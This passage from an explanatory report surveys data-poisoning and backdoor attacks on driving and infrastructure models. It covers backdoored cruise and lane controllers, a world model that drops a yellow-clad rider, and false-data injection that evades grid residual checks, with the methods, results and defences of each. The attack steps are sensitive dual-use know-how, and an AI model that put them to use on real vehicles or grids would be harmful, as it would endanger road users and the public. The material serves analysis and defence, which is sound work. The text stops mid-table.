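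| Poisoning rate | Extra misses, original files | Extra misses, GAN-generated files |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% (about 7 of 300) | 6.4% (about 38 of 300) |
| 20% | 2.8% (about 17 of 300) | 12% (about 72 of 300) |
| 40% | 5.8% (about 35 of 300) | 17.6% (about 106 of 300) |

The study reports the F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of plain accuracy. F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right. The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. With the original files, F1 was about 0.95 at 20% poisoning and 0.93 at 40%, and the Matthews coefficient was about 0.90 and 0.88. With GAN-generated files at 40% poisoning, F1 was 0.79 and the Matthews coefficient was 0.70.

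The GAN failed to clean the data even at the 10% rate, when most shapes were undamaged. Lazrag and colleagues suggest that augmentation shifted emphasis towards features that clean and poisoned examples share. The result applies only to one GAN and one kind of damage. For that class, the classifier also trained on generated shapes instead of the originals, whereas a team building a driving system would more likely add generated examples to real ones.

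The shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects, not from road scans. Real LiDAR scans of a car are already sparse and show only the sides facing the sensor, so losing half the points might matter more or less than it did here. The study also estimates that at 40% poisoning, the probability of an effect on a vehicle's decision-making rises from 4% with the original files to 13% with the GAN. The researchers calculated these figures from a dependency diagram, setting some of its probabilities by judgement, and did not test either classifier in a moving vehicle.

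### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Deleting points at random is a crude attack. A capable attacker would look for the change that does the most harm after the victim has trained on it. With D for the clean dataset and D′ for the poisoned one, the problem is

choose D′ to maximise harm(θ*)

subject to distance(D′, D) ≤ ε

where θ* = the parameters θ that minimise training loss(θ, D′)

The attacker solves the first line, and the victim solves the last by ordinary training. The budget ε limits how many records the attacker can change or by how much. Testing a candidate change properly is difficult because it takes effect only through training, so the attacker must retrain the model or estimate the result. In Gupta and Passerone's version, the poisoned data must also remain statistically close enough to the original to pass validation checks.

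The harm from general degradation is measured as the average error over all inputs, while the harm from a targeted attack is the error on inputs the attacker has picked, such as cyclists at night. Gupta and Passerone write that general degradation typically requires access to more of the data, while a few well-chosen samples can be enough for a targeted attack. Targeted damage is also harder to notice. If cyclists at night make up 0.5% of a test set, a model that misses every one of them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. Backdoors narrow the target further, to inputs that contain a trigger.

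Faults can be just as selective. A camera that washes out at sunset spoils only the sunset clips, and the average may hide it.

### One false record in a straight-line fit

Training can give a single record far more influence than its share of the data suggests. Suppose a roadside detector reports x waiting cars, someone counts the true number y, and an engineer fits the line y = βx by least squares. The best slope is

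β = sum of x × y / sum of x²

A least-squares line through the origin, fitted to three accurate records of detected and actual cars, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), has a slope of 14/14, or 1. Adding a false record, (10, 0), in which the detector reported ten cars on an empty road, lowers the slope to 14/114, or about 0.12. When the detector later correctly reports three cars, the model predicts about 0.37.

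The false record has this much influence because least squares weights each record by x², so the false record gets 100/114, or 88%, of the total weight. Bringing the slope back to 0.99 would take about 2,100 accurate records like the first three.

Every reading has the same weight in a mean, so if a share p of the readings shifts by an amount d, the mean moves by p × d. For example, shifting 1% of the readings by 10 cars moves the mean by 0.1 of a car. In the straight-line fit, by contrast, an attacker who can choose x can also choose how much the record affects the line.

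The false record was labelled correctly, since the road was empty, but accurate labelling does not always make a false reading harmless. A model with a single input can respond to phantom cars only by giving less weight to every report, including the true ones. With a second input that distinguishes phantoms from real cars, it could learn to give less weight only to the phantoms.

Large neural networks are more flexible than a straight line and can often fit one odd record without changing their predictions much for other inputs. The harm from that record then depends on how closely it resembles the inputs that matter later.

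### Steering a transport model towards a chosen rule

An attacker may want a particular model and not merely a bad one. For this case, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, rewrite the attacker's goal as

minimise |S(x) − y*| subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

Here x̄ is the clean data, x is the poisoned data, S(x) is the model trained on x, and y* is the model the attacker wants. ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems. Replacing the goal with −|S(x) − S(x̄)| gives the more familiar attack, which moves the model as far as possible from its original state in any direction.

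The team attacked a classifier that uses a vehicle's sideways speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead to predict whether it will change lanes. The training data came from recorded traffic on the US-101 highway. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight line. Trained on clean data, it gave sideways speed a weight of −7.64 and the gap a weight of −13.34. The team tried to make the two weights equal while keeping every altered speed and gap within physically possible limits.

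The researchers changed one point at a time and retrained the classifier after each change. They reached the target by slightly altering four points, which shifted the dividing line considerably. Such a classifier depends only on the points near the line or on the wrong side of it, which helps explain why so few were enough.

An existing gradient-based attack stalled after a few steps. Constraints in a transport model can make the slope of its solution change abruptly as the data changes, so the gradient may not exist. The function |x| has the same problem at zero, where its slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Wang and colleagues used the solution's one-sided slopes to choose each change to the data.

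The attack was simulated, with an attacker who knew the model and all its training data. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that training has a single best solution, which is often untrue of neural networks. The experiment changed the model's decision rule but did not measure any effect on traffic. The attacker's ability to insert false data is more realistic, because transport services collect trajectories from phones and vehicles, and a user can send false ones without breaking into anything.

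### Testing and release

A new model normally has to pass tests before release, but a test exposes a learned error only if the test's reference answers are independent of that error. Abbaspour and colleagues describe public driving datasets in which the same streets appear in both the training and the test data, which inflates the scores of mapping models. When researchers separated the data by location, performance dropped significantly. Overlap can also hide a sensor error, because if one badly calibrated vehicle contributes to both sets, a model scores higher for reproducing that vehicle's bias.

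Simulation can reveal which objects a model misses, because the simulator has an exact list of the objects it created. Waymo (2026) considers replaying recorded drives insufficient, since the recorded traffic does not react to the car, and uses simulations in which other road users respond. A model that has learned to ignore pedestrians with few LiDAR points should fail such a test, provided the simulated LiDAR sometimes returns few points from a pedestrian.

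Simulators and graders are increasingly learned models too. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to the reliance on synthetic data: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" At Waymo, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. A blind spot in that model could in principle affect all three, although each then receives its own training and a separate safety review precedes release. Waymo responds to the criticism by citing its safety record over 127 million miles without a human driver, with a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Crash reports provide evidence from outside the models, but they arrive after release and provide little information about rare errors.

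### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices keep their data and send model updates to a server. *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* (2025) applies this to electricity meters. Each meter trains a forecasting model on its household's consumption and sends the parameters to the utility, which combines them into a shared model. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the utility from inspecting the readings behind an update.

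The usual way to combine updates is a weighted average:

new shared model = old shared model + sum of (weight × update)

Federated averaging weights each device's update by the device's share of the training data in that round. With ten devices holding equal amounts of data, one false update moves the shared model by a tenth of the update's size. An attacker can offset this by multiplying the update by ten, but a server that can see individual updates may notice one that large.

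*BRFID* (2026) measured the dilution in a system that detects network intrusions. One of three participants flipped labels on its own data, while the other two were honest. When it flipped 60% of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell from 0.9996 to 0.8433, but the shared model's accuracy remained stable. The test used network traffic, not sensor readings. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) cites attacks on models that recognise a wearer's activity from motion sensors, including some models trained by federated learning.

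Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that many published attacks assume more access than a real attacker would have. In their example of a system that picks 10 of 100 devices at random in each round, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four compromised devices into a round. In their tests under practical conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several lost effectiveness or visibly damaged the model's normal performance.

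That is less reassuring about faults than about attackers. A faulty software update that makes every meter of one model read low can affect 71 of 100 devices without any break-in, and averaging does not dilute an error that most participants share. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which have no stated defence against harmful updates.

### Models that adapt while running

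Some models update themselves during use, so a false reading can change them without passing through a labelling team or a release test. Stream learners, for example, take in labelled records one after another. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned five of them, using data from a network of connected devices. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced the accuracy of one learner, Leveraging Bagging, from 0.898 to 0.191, and that of another, Streaming Random Patches, from 0.936 to 0.286.

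Two other learners stayed at 0.942, probably because they always gave the most common answer, not because they resisted the poisoning. Their precision was 0.888, the square of 0.942, and a model that always gives the most common answer would get exactly these scores if that answer were right 94.2% of the time. Leveraging Bagging did worse than such a model even on clean data. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning can severely degrade an adapting model, but gives little indication of how much a good one's performance would drop.

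Random errors of up to 10% of each input's range, with correct labels, are closer to what a bad sensor produces. Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell from 0.894 to 0.607 when these errors affected 40% of the records, but was 0.942 when they affected all of them. Poisoning can also cause false alarms in software that detects real changes in the data. One such detector raised no alarms for Leveraging Bagging on clean data, but raised 15 when 40% of the labels were flipped. Nwokoye and colleagues warn that these false alarms can make a system reset its model too early.

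Test-time adaptation does without labels. The model adjusts its parameters to each batch of live inputs, often by making its own predictions more confident. One common measure of doubt is entropy:

entropy = −sum of (p × ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gives each answer. If it rates a phantom as 60% likely to be a vehicle and 40% likely to be nothing, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. An update that reduces entropy will therefore tend to strengthen the belief in the phantom, and the error confirms itself within moments instead of over a training cycle.

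*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack on a shared model that adapts to batches of inputs from several users. The attacker added inputs to a batch to change the model's answers for other users' images that carried a chosen mark. On standard image benchmarks, about 90% of those images received the wrong label the attacker wanted, while the overall mix of answers looked normal. The attacker had a copy of the original model and needed inputs in the same batch as the victims'. These conditions fit a cloud service that adapts to many devices at once better than a car that adapts only to its own cameras. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) considers devices that adapt in use and also share updates, and cites experiments in which a few poisoned live samples substantially degraded adaptation.

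### Has it happened to a deployed model?

This research includes no confirmed case of a deployed model being poisoned through its sensors. The real-world demonstrations that Gupta and Passerone list, such as altered traffic signs, spoofed LiDAR obstacles and patterned clothing, all deceive a running model. The poisoning experiments used public datasets, simulations or benchmark images.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. To confirm one, an operator would have to find the original recording, trace how its label changed, identify the model releases trained on it and show that the false reading caused a later error. Few outsiders could do that, and a company that did would have little reason to publish it.

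Accidental errors in training data are easier to document. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* found label errors in KITTI and BDD, two widely used driving datasets, although these were annotation mistakes, not corrupted readings. Pulse oximeters are a closer parallel. They tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, and their readings are stored in the hospital records used to train models.

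## Hidden behaviour planted through poisoned driving data

A backdoor is harder to find than a general loss of accuracy, because a test set rarely contains a trigger that the testers don't know about. If p is the share of test cases with the trigger, then

test error = (1 − p) × error without trigger + p × error with trigger

If few test inputs contain the trigger, the model's failures on them hardly change its test score. If none do, the model could fail every time the trigger appears in use without affecting that score.

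There may be far too many possible triggers for testers to try. An extreme case is VillainNet, an attack described in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. It targets super networks, which contain many smaller networks and switch between them as conditions change. The attacker poisons one of up to 10 quintillion of these subnetworks, and the backdoor stays dormant until the system uses that one. The attack then succeeded 99% of the time, and the researchers estimate that checking for it would take 66 times as much computing. The article warns that any AI-driven vehicle could be affected, but the attack depends on a super network.

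### Controllers tuned on altered logs

Backdoors can be planted in systems simpler than a large neural network. In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted them in the simple controllers that turn a planned speed or position into throttle, brake and steering commands. They attacked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, and lane keeping.

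One of the two controller types they used, PID (proportional–integral–derivative), works from the error e, the difference between a measured value and the desired one:

command = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The other type, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), multiplies several errors by a set of gains K. For cruise control, the errors include those in the gap and the relative speed. The gains balance small errors against gentle commands.

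Engineers can tune both types from recorded trajectories, which consist of the commands U that a car received and the measurements Y that followed. Altering the recordings therefore changes the gains. A PID controller has only three gains, too few to store an image of a trigger, so the attacker has to change how the car and controller respond together. Burbano and colleagues altered the recordings to produce a controller that behaves normally in most traffic but overreacts to disturbances with one particular rhythm.

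The attack maximises a quantity called the H-infinity norm:

‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of σmax(G(e^jω))

Here G describes how the controlled car responds to a steady oscillation of frequency ω, and σmax is the largest amplification at that frequency. The supremum, sup, takes the highest value over all frequencies, so the norm is the greatest factor by which the system can amplify any steady oscillation. Engineers often express this factor in decibels, as 20 × log10 of the factor, so 0 dB means no amplification and 14 dB means about fivefold.

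The attacker's problem is a version of the two-level poisoning problem, with this norm as the harm:

choose ΔY and ΔU to maximise ‖G‖∞ for the controller tuned on Y + ΔY and U + ΔU

subject to: largest change to any value ≤ ε

share of values changed = α

ρ(A) < 1

The matrix A describes how errors carry over from one time step to the next, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, errors die out and the system is stable. Designers would notice an unstable controller and discard it, but a stable one can still strongly amplify disturbances. For a single oscillating mode, the peak gain is 1 / (1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ is 0.5 and 5 when ρ is 0.8.

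The algorithm calculates how strongly each recorded value affects the norm and selects the most influential ones. It then repeatedly shifts these values in the harmful direction, caps each change at ε, and retunes the controller. If the controller becomes unstable, the algorithm stops and returns the last stable version. LQR tuning is an optimisation problem, so the researchers derived each value's effect from the conditions that the solution to that problem must satisfy. This cut the computing time for the cruise controller from 448 seconds to under 10.

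The changes can be tiny. For the LQR lane-keeping controller, changing 10% of the values by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset raised the norm from 0 to 7.96 dB, a factor of 2.5. Another table in the paper gives 5.44 dB for the same poisoned controller, so the exact figure is uncertain. When each change was limited to 0.04%, changing 10% of the values had little effect (1.03 dB), but changing half of them produced 9.43 dB.

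If the largest value were a distance of 10 metres, a change of 0.1% would be one centimetre, which is within a LiDAR's normal error. Checking each reading for errors beyond normal noise would find nothing, because the harm comes from the pattern of changes across many readings.

### Crashes and lane departures

Burbano and colleagues tested the cruise controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker drives in front of an ordinary car with clean cruise control, and the victim follows that car. When the attacker slows down and speeds up rhythmically, the middle car copies the rhythm and passes it on to the victim. The victim then hits the middle car, while the attacker drives away undamaged.

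The simulations covered speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and gaps of 15 and 20 metres.

| Controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes with backdoor | Crashes without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3 m/s² | 33% | 0% |
| PID | 3.5–5 m/s² | 100% | 0% |
| LQR | 0.5–3 m/s² | 78% | 0% |
| LQR | 3.5–5 m/s² | 100% | 0% |

In one LQR run at 72 km/h, the trigger frequency was 0.55 radians per second, or one cycle about every 11 seconds. The attacker braked, then began to accelerate after 5.5 seconds, but the victim kept braking until 7 seconds. When the attacker braked again at 11 seconds, the victim was still speeding up and reached 100 km/h. The victim slowed too late, at 12 seconds, and hit the middle car with a speed difference of about 19 km/h.

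The attacker does not have to perform the manoeuvre exactly. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, and with errors of up to 1 m/s², 60% of the crashes still occurred. But repeatedly braking and accelerating at 3.5 m/s² or more would be conspicuous on a highway, so the results at lower accelerations are more relevant to a covert attack.

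For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road that disturb the car's estimate of the lane centre. The patches' spacing and the car's speed determine how often the disturbance repeats, so a given spacing works only in a narrow range of speeds. The researchers set the disturbance just high enough for a car with a clean controller to touch the lane marking. The same disturbance pushed the backdoored car over the marking by 62% of the car's width with PID control and 43% with LQR, or about 1.3 and 0.9 metres for the simulated car, which was 2.09 metres wide.

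The team also installed a backdoored controller in a small robotic car that followed another at 1 m/s, with target gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 metres. Half the attacks caused a collision when the leading car varied its speed by 0.25 m/s, and all of them did when it varied by 0.5 or 0.75 m/s. The car never crashed with the clean controller. These tests show that the attack works with real sensors and motors, though the cars moved at walking pace with no other car between them.

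The victims in these experiments had no anomaly detection or evasive manoeuvres. A separate automatic emergency brake might prevent some of the crashes.

### Why a search for crashes missed the trigger

Burbano and colleagues also tried to find the backdoor with Acero, a falsification tool that searches for manoeuvres that make a driving system fail. Acero controlled the attacker's car for more than 15 hours per controller. In 30 runs on each, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller.

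Acero searches for throttle and brake actions that minimise the time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At each step, it chooses the action that reduces this time most. The backdoor manoeuvre requires the attacker to let the time to collision increase for a while before it falls sharply, so Acero abandons the manoeuvre before that fall.

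This is a weakness of one search method, and a different test could find the backdoor quickly. An engineer could make the leading car oscillate at one frequency after another, or calculate the controller's frequency response from a model of the car. Control engineers already use the peak of this response, called the H-infinity norm, to design robust controllers. The LQR cruise controller's fivefold peak should stand out in such a test. The poisoned PID controller peaked at only 3.3 dB, a factor of about 1.5, which an engineer might accept as ordinary tuning.

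### Limiting the amplification

Regularisation, the simpler of the paper's two defences, adds a penalty to the tuning problem. For PID, the penalty is λ × (Kp² + Ki² + Kd²), so it increases with the size of the gains. The table shows the peak amplification of the poisoned controllers, using the best result for λ between 0.01 and 100.

| Controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
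| PID, cruise control | 3.3 dB | 0.93 dB |
| PID, lane keeping | 7.96 dB | 3.67 dB |
| LQR, cruise control | 14.31 dB | 14.31 dB |
| LQR, lane keeping | 5.44 dB | 0 dB |

Regularisation had no effect on the LQR cruise controller, which had the highest peak. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities and not to the gains, so the final gains can still amplify one frequency sharply. For PID, a heavy penalty pushes all three gains towards zero, and a controller with zero gains does not respond. Burbano and colleagues don't report how accurately the regularised controllers kept their gap or lane, so the regularisation that lowered the peaks may also have made the driving sluggish.

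Their other defence, robust optimisation, limits the amplification directly:

choose K to minimise the normal control cost

subject to ‖G‖∞ ≤ γ for every dataset within ε of the recorded one

An attacker may have poisoned the recorded data, but if they changed no value by more than ε, the true data is among the datasets within ε of the recorded one. There are infinitely many such datasets, so checking each is impossible. The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, replaces the conditions for all of them with a single matrix inequality that standard software can handle.

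With this defence, the attacker caused no crashes in several simulations. The protected controller's frequency response stayed very close to that of a clean controller, which suggests little loss of normal performance, although the paper gives no tracking errors here either. The defence covers only LQR, and its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker's changes exceed the limit ε that the designer assumed. A larger ε protects against larger changes but leaves less freedom to optimise normal driving.

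### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

A video world model predicts the next frames of a driving scene, and a planner can use the model's internal representation of that future to choose a path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned such a model with short clips from the nuScenes driving dataset. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the four frames the model observes and left the four it has to predict as recorded, so the model learned to predict that such riders disappear.

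A model trained with 5% of its clips poisoned left the rider out of all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. The planner, which the researchers trained only on clean driving, then often continued towards the rider. Both failures occurred together in 86.2% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the clean model. With 2.5% of the clips poisoned, they occurred together in 70% of tests.

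On clean recordings, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean model in both image quality and path prediction, so ordinary tests would have favoured them. However, the trigger was not very specific. A rider in blue caused the joint failure in 24.6% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so a test set with many riders might have revealed a problem. Shuai and colleagues examined predicted paths without letting the system drive, so they did not measure collisions. Their only check on the model was its performance on clean data.

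### A manoeuvre that makes the car swerve

The trigger can also be the movement of other cars. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards. In one version, two cars pass the attacked car at the same time, one on each side, and it suddenly turns left.

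The team poisoned 10% of the data and added an equal number of decoys, which were recordings of similar manoeuvres with correct driving. Without decoys, the victim model also swerved when only one car passed, and manoeuvres resembling the trigger caused failures in up to 100% of tests. Decoys reduced this to at most 13%.

In simulation, the double pass made the main test policy fail every time, at all three levels of difficulty. A harder trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, caused failure in 56% of tests on the hardest roads. Without a trigger, the poisoned policies failed in 21% to 33% of tests on those roads, compared with 18% for the clean policy, which gives a tester some chance of noticing a problem.

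Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. Smoothing averages each recorded action with its neighbours, which blurs sudden manoeuvres. It reduced the failure rate for planted braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but did not change the rate for the left turn. The other defence, DP-SGD, limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds noise. It left the failure rate at 100% for both actions.

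In a sample of recorded US traffic, double passes made up 0.13% of passing events. If events are independent, a test with 1,000 passing events has a 27% chance of containing no double pass. A small test might therefore miss this trigger, but a large fleet would encounter many double passes after release and might activate it by accident.

### A printed shape that turns a car into road

Road-scene segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel in an image. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added small semi-transparent circles or triangles to training images and changed the labels of selected pixels. In one attack, a circle on a car made the model label the car as road. Others made the model label empty road as a car, or a sidewalk as road, and one worked only on red cars.

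With 20% of the training images poisoned, the model labelled 94% of the targeted car pixels as road. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.631, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.632 for a model trained without poisoned images. With 5% poisoned, the attacks still changed the labels of 85% to 93% of the pixels they targeted. An attempt to make the model label trains as road changed only 1% of the pixels, which the researchers attribute to the shortage of trains in the dataset.

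Zhang and colleagues tested six defences. Retraining the model on clean data equal to 10% of the dataset cut the car-to-road attack's success rate from 94% to 53%. Removing little-used parts of the network left the rate at about 93%, and a method that isolates suspicious training examples left it at 78%. Three methods for detecting poisoned images did little better than guessing. Segmentation attacks change only part of an image's labels, so they may have little effect on measures that cover the whole image. The researchers discuss putting printed shapes on real cars but did not test this on a road.

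| Target | Poisoned share | Trigger | Effect | Result against defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video world model (Shuai and colleagues) | 2.5% or 5% | Oncoming rider in yellow | Rider missing from the forecast, and planner does not avoid the rider | Passed clean validation; no other defence tested |
| Learned driving policy (Chen and colleagues) | 10%, plus as many decoys | Manoeuvre by two other cars | Sudden left turn or braking | Smoothing helped against braking only; DP-SGD failed |
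| Road-scene segmentation (Zhang and colleagues) | 20%; still effective at 5% | Small printed shape | Car labelled as road, or road as car | Retraining on clean data roughly halved success; five other methods did less |

### Who could alter the data?

Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compromise the data loggers in a carmaker's test vehicles or corrupt data from an outside supplier. A technician, a supplier of logging software or an employee who can edit stored recordings might have the necessary access. The attacker also needs a model of how the car moves, knowledge of the tuning method and the recordings themselves, because the algorithm calculates each change from them. An insider could have all of this, but an outsider who has broken into a single logger might not.

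Developers often tune or adapt models on datasets much smaller than everything a large fleet records, so an attacker may not face the huge task of poisoning 5% of the fleet's recordings. In *BadDreamer*, poisoning 5% of the data took 1,500 edited frames. BDD100K, the main dataset in the segmentation experiments, has only 10,000 images with segmentation labels, so 5% is at most 500 images.

The attacks differ in whether the attacker must also change labels. *BADControl* changes recorded measurements and commands and involves no labels. Shuai and colleagues edit only the observed frames and leave the frames that serve as the correct answer unchanged, so a supplier of video clips could carry out this attack without any role in labelling.

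Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change both images and pixel labels. A dishonest labelling company could supply the false labels, but it would also have to return altered images, unless someone had put the shapes on real cars before the recording.

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has the most access, enough to change the victim's recorded actions and rewards as well as add manoeuvres. They justify this by pointing to the industry's reliance on outside annotators, and note that the nuScenes and PandaSet datasets credit Scale AI for labelling. But annotators normally mark objects in a scene. Steering and throttle values come from the car's own log, and software usually calculates the rewards, so a labelling contract alone would probably not give an attacker enough access.

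An attacker also could not carry out any of these attacks just by staging a scene in front of a passing fleet car. The recordings would include a printed shape on a real car, but an honest annotator would still label the car correctly, and training on that example would teach the model to ignore the shape.

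## Why checks and sensor fusion miss false readings

Most systems compare a reading with others before acting on it. A power grid's control centre checks hundreds of meter readings against a model of the network, and an automated car combines data from cameras, LiDAR and motion sensors. These comparisons catch many faults, but they only show whether the readings are consistent with each other, and consistent readings can all be wrong.

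### The residual test

A control centre uses readings of voltage and power flow to estimate the condition of the whole grid, including the voltage angle at each bus, a point where lines meet. A simplified linear model relates the two:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the meter noise. The matrix H follows from the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and each of its rows gives the reading that one meter should show for a given state. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so noise normally prevents any state from matching every reading exactly. The estimator picks the closest match, with more weight on the more accurate meters:

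x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix containing 1/σ² for each meter, where σ is the meter's typical error. The standard test squares the residuals, z − Hx̂, weights them by W and adds them up. If the total, J, exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

With m readings, n unknowns and normally distributed noise, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose a false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses a 14-bus test grid with 68 readings and 27 unknowns, which gives 41 degrees of freedom. J averages about 41, and a threshold of 56.9 causes false alarms about 5% of the time.

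The simplest example is two equally accurate gauges that measure the same water level. The true level is 10, and the best estimate is the average of the two readings.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One shifted by 5 | 15 and 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 |
| Both shifted by 5 | 15 and 15 | 15 | 0 and 0 |

The residuals trigger an alarm when one gauge is wrong, but they don't show which gauge is faulty. An equal error in both gauges triggers no alarm, because the readings fit a level of 15 perfectly.

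### An attack that leaves no residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. The attacker chooses an error c to introduce into the estimated state, then adds a = Hc to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would change if the true state changed by c. The new estimate is

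(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack. No test based on the residual alone can detect the change. In the gauge example, H is a column of two ones, c is 5 and a is (5, 5).

Grid engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that mask one another. But Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that all of these methods used the same residual test to detect whether any readings were bad.

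The attacker has to know H and change the readings before they reach the estimator. In simulations of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker had to control 10 meters in most cases to introduce a chosen error into one state variable. Any meter that the attacker can't alter restricts the choice of c, because the entry of Hc for that meter must be zero. If the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state, the only c that satisfies this condition is zero, and the attack is impossible. With the two gauges, protecting one would be enough to prevent the attack.

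Real grids are nonlinear, but they are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. A nonlinear function h replaces H, and an attacker who knows h can add h(x + c) − h(x) to the readings. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues used this method in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) to shift a voltage angle by 4 degrees in a simulated 14-bus grid. J averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack.

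Attackers with incomplete knowledge did much worse. An attack designed with the linear model passed the nonlinear test only when the attacker knew between half and all of the network's layout. In a related test on the linear model, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

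Suppose several sensors measure the same quantity without noise and an attacker can corrupt up to s of them. Having s + 1 sensors is enough to detect false readings, because at least one sensor is correct and will disagree with them. Identifying the false sensors takes at least 2s + 1. With only 2s, half could read 10 and half 15, and either half could be false. With one more, the correct sensors always outnumber the false ones.

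*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studied how resilient linear systems are to such attacks. When sensors measure different things, resilience depends on what they measure as well as how many there are. To tolerate s false sensors, the operator must be able to work out the state after removing any 2s sensors. Otherwise, there are two states that only some set of 2s sensors can distinguish. If s of those sensors falsely indicate one state and the other s correctly indicate the other, the data do not show which state is real.

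The rule has strict assumptions. *Secure state-estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Tabuada and Shoukry, 2019) describes a linear system in which the operator doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls, and the false values can be any size. Noise weakens the guarantee because a false reading can fall within the normal error of the correct ones. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) therefore derives limits on how accurate the estimate can be under attack.

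In practice, the hardest assumption to justify is the limit s on the number of corrupted sensors. Three LiDARs of the same model count as three sensors, but a technique that works on one may work on all of them. The radio interference in the PhantomLiDAR experiments removed points from all five models tested. An intruder on the network that carries the readings may not have to attack the sensors separately.

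### Errors that grow slowly

Many systems check each new reading against a prediction based on their previous estimate. False readings can therefore pull the estimate far from the true value if they drift slowly enough. Suppose a car updates its estimated position every second, adopts each new reading in full and rejects any that is more than 0.5 metres from the prediction. If the error in the readings grows by 0.4 metres a second, every reading passes the check, and after a minute the estimated position is wrong by 24 metres.

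The gain K, the weight of a new reading in the estimate, affects how fast an attacker can go. With a lower gain, the estimate lags behind the drifting reading, and the residual rises towards

residual = drift per update / K

If the gain K is 0.3, a drift of 0.4 metres per update eventually produces a residual of 1.3 metres, which the check would reject. The attacker has to keep the drift below 0.15 metres per update, but that still allows an error of almost 9 metres after a minute. A lower gain also makes the system slower to correct its own mistakes, so designers can't keep reducing it until the problem disappears.

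The work-in-progress paper *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with LiDAR. The driving systems Autoware and Apollo can locate a car by matching LiDAR points to a stored 3D map. The paper examines the matching method, the normal distributions transform (NDT), which divides the map into cells. NDT starts from the car's last estimated position and moves the new scan until its points best fit the nearby cells.

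Points with no map cell nearby don't affect the estimated position, so a false object in the middle of the road doesn't change it. But a false wall that starts where the real wall stands and then slides along it pulls the estimate with it. Each estimate is the starting point for the next match, so a large error can remain after the attack stops.

The researchers simulated a car waiting at a traffic light while part of a wall, or a pair of poles, moved at 0.1 metres a second. They then added accurate speed and motion readings.

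| Scene | Largest error, LiDAR matching alone | Largest error, with motion sensors |
|---|---|---|
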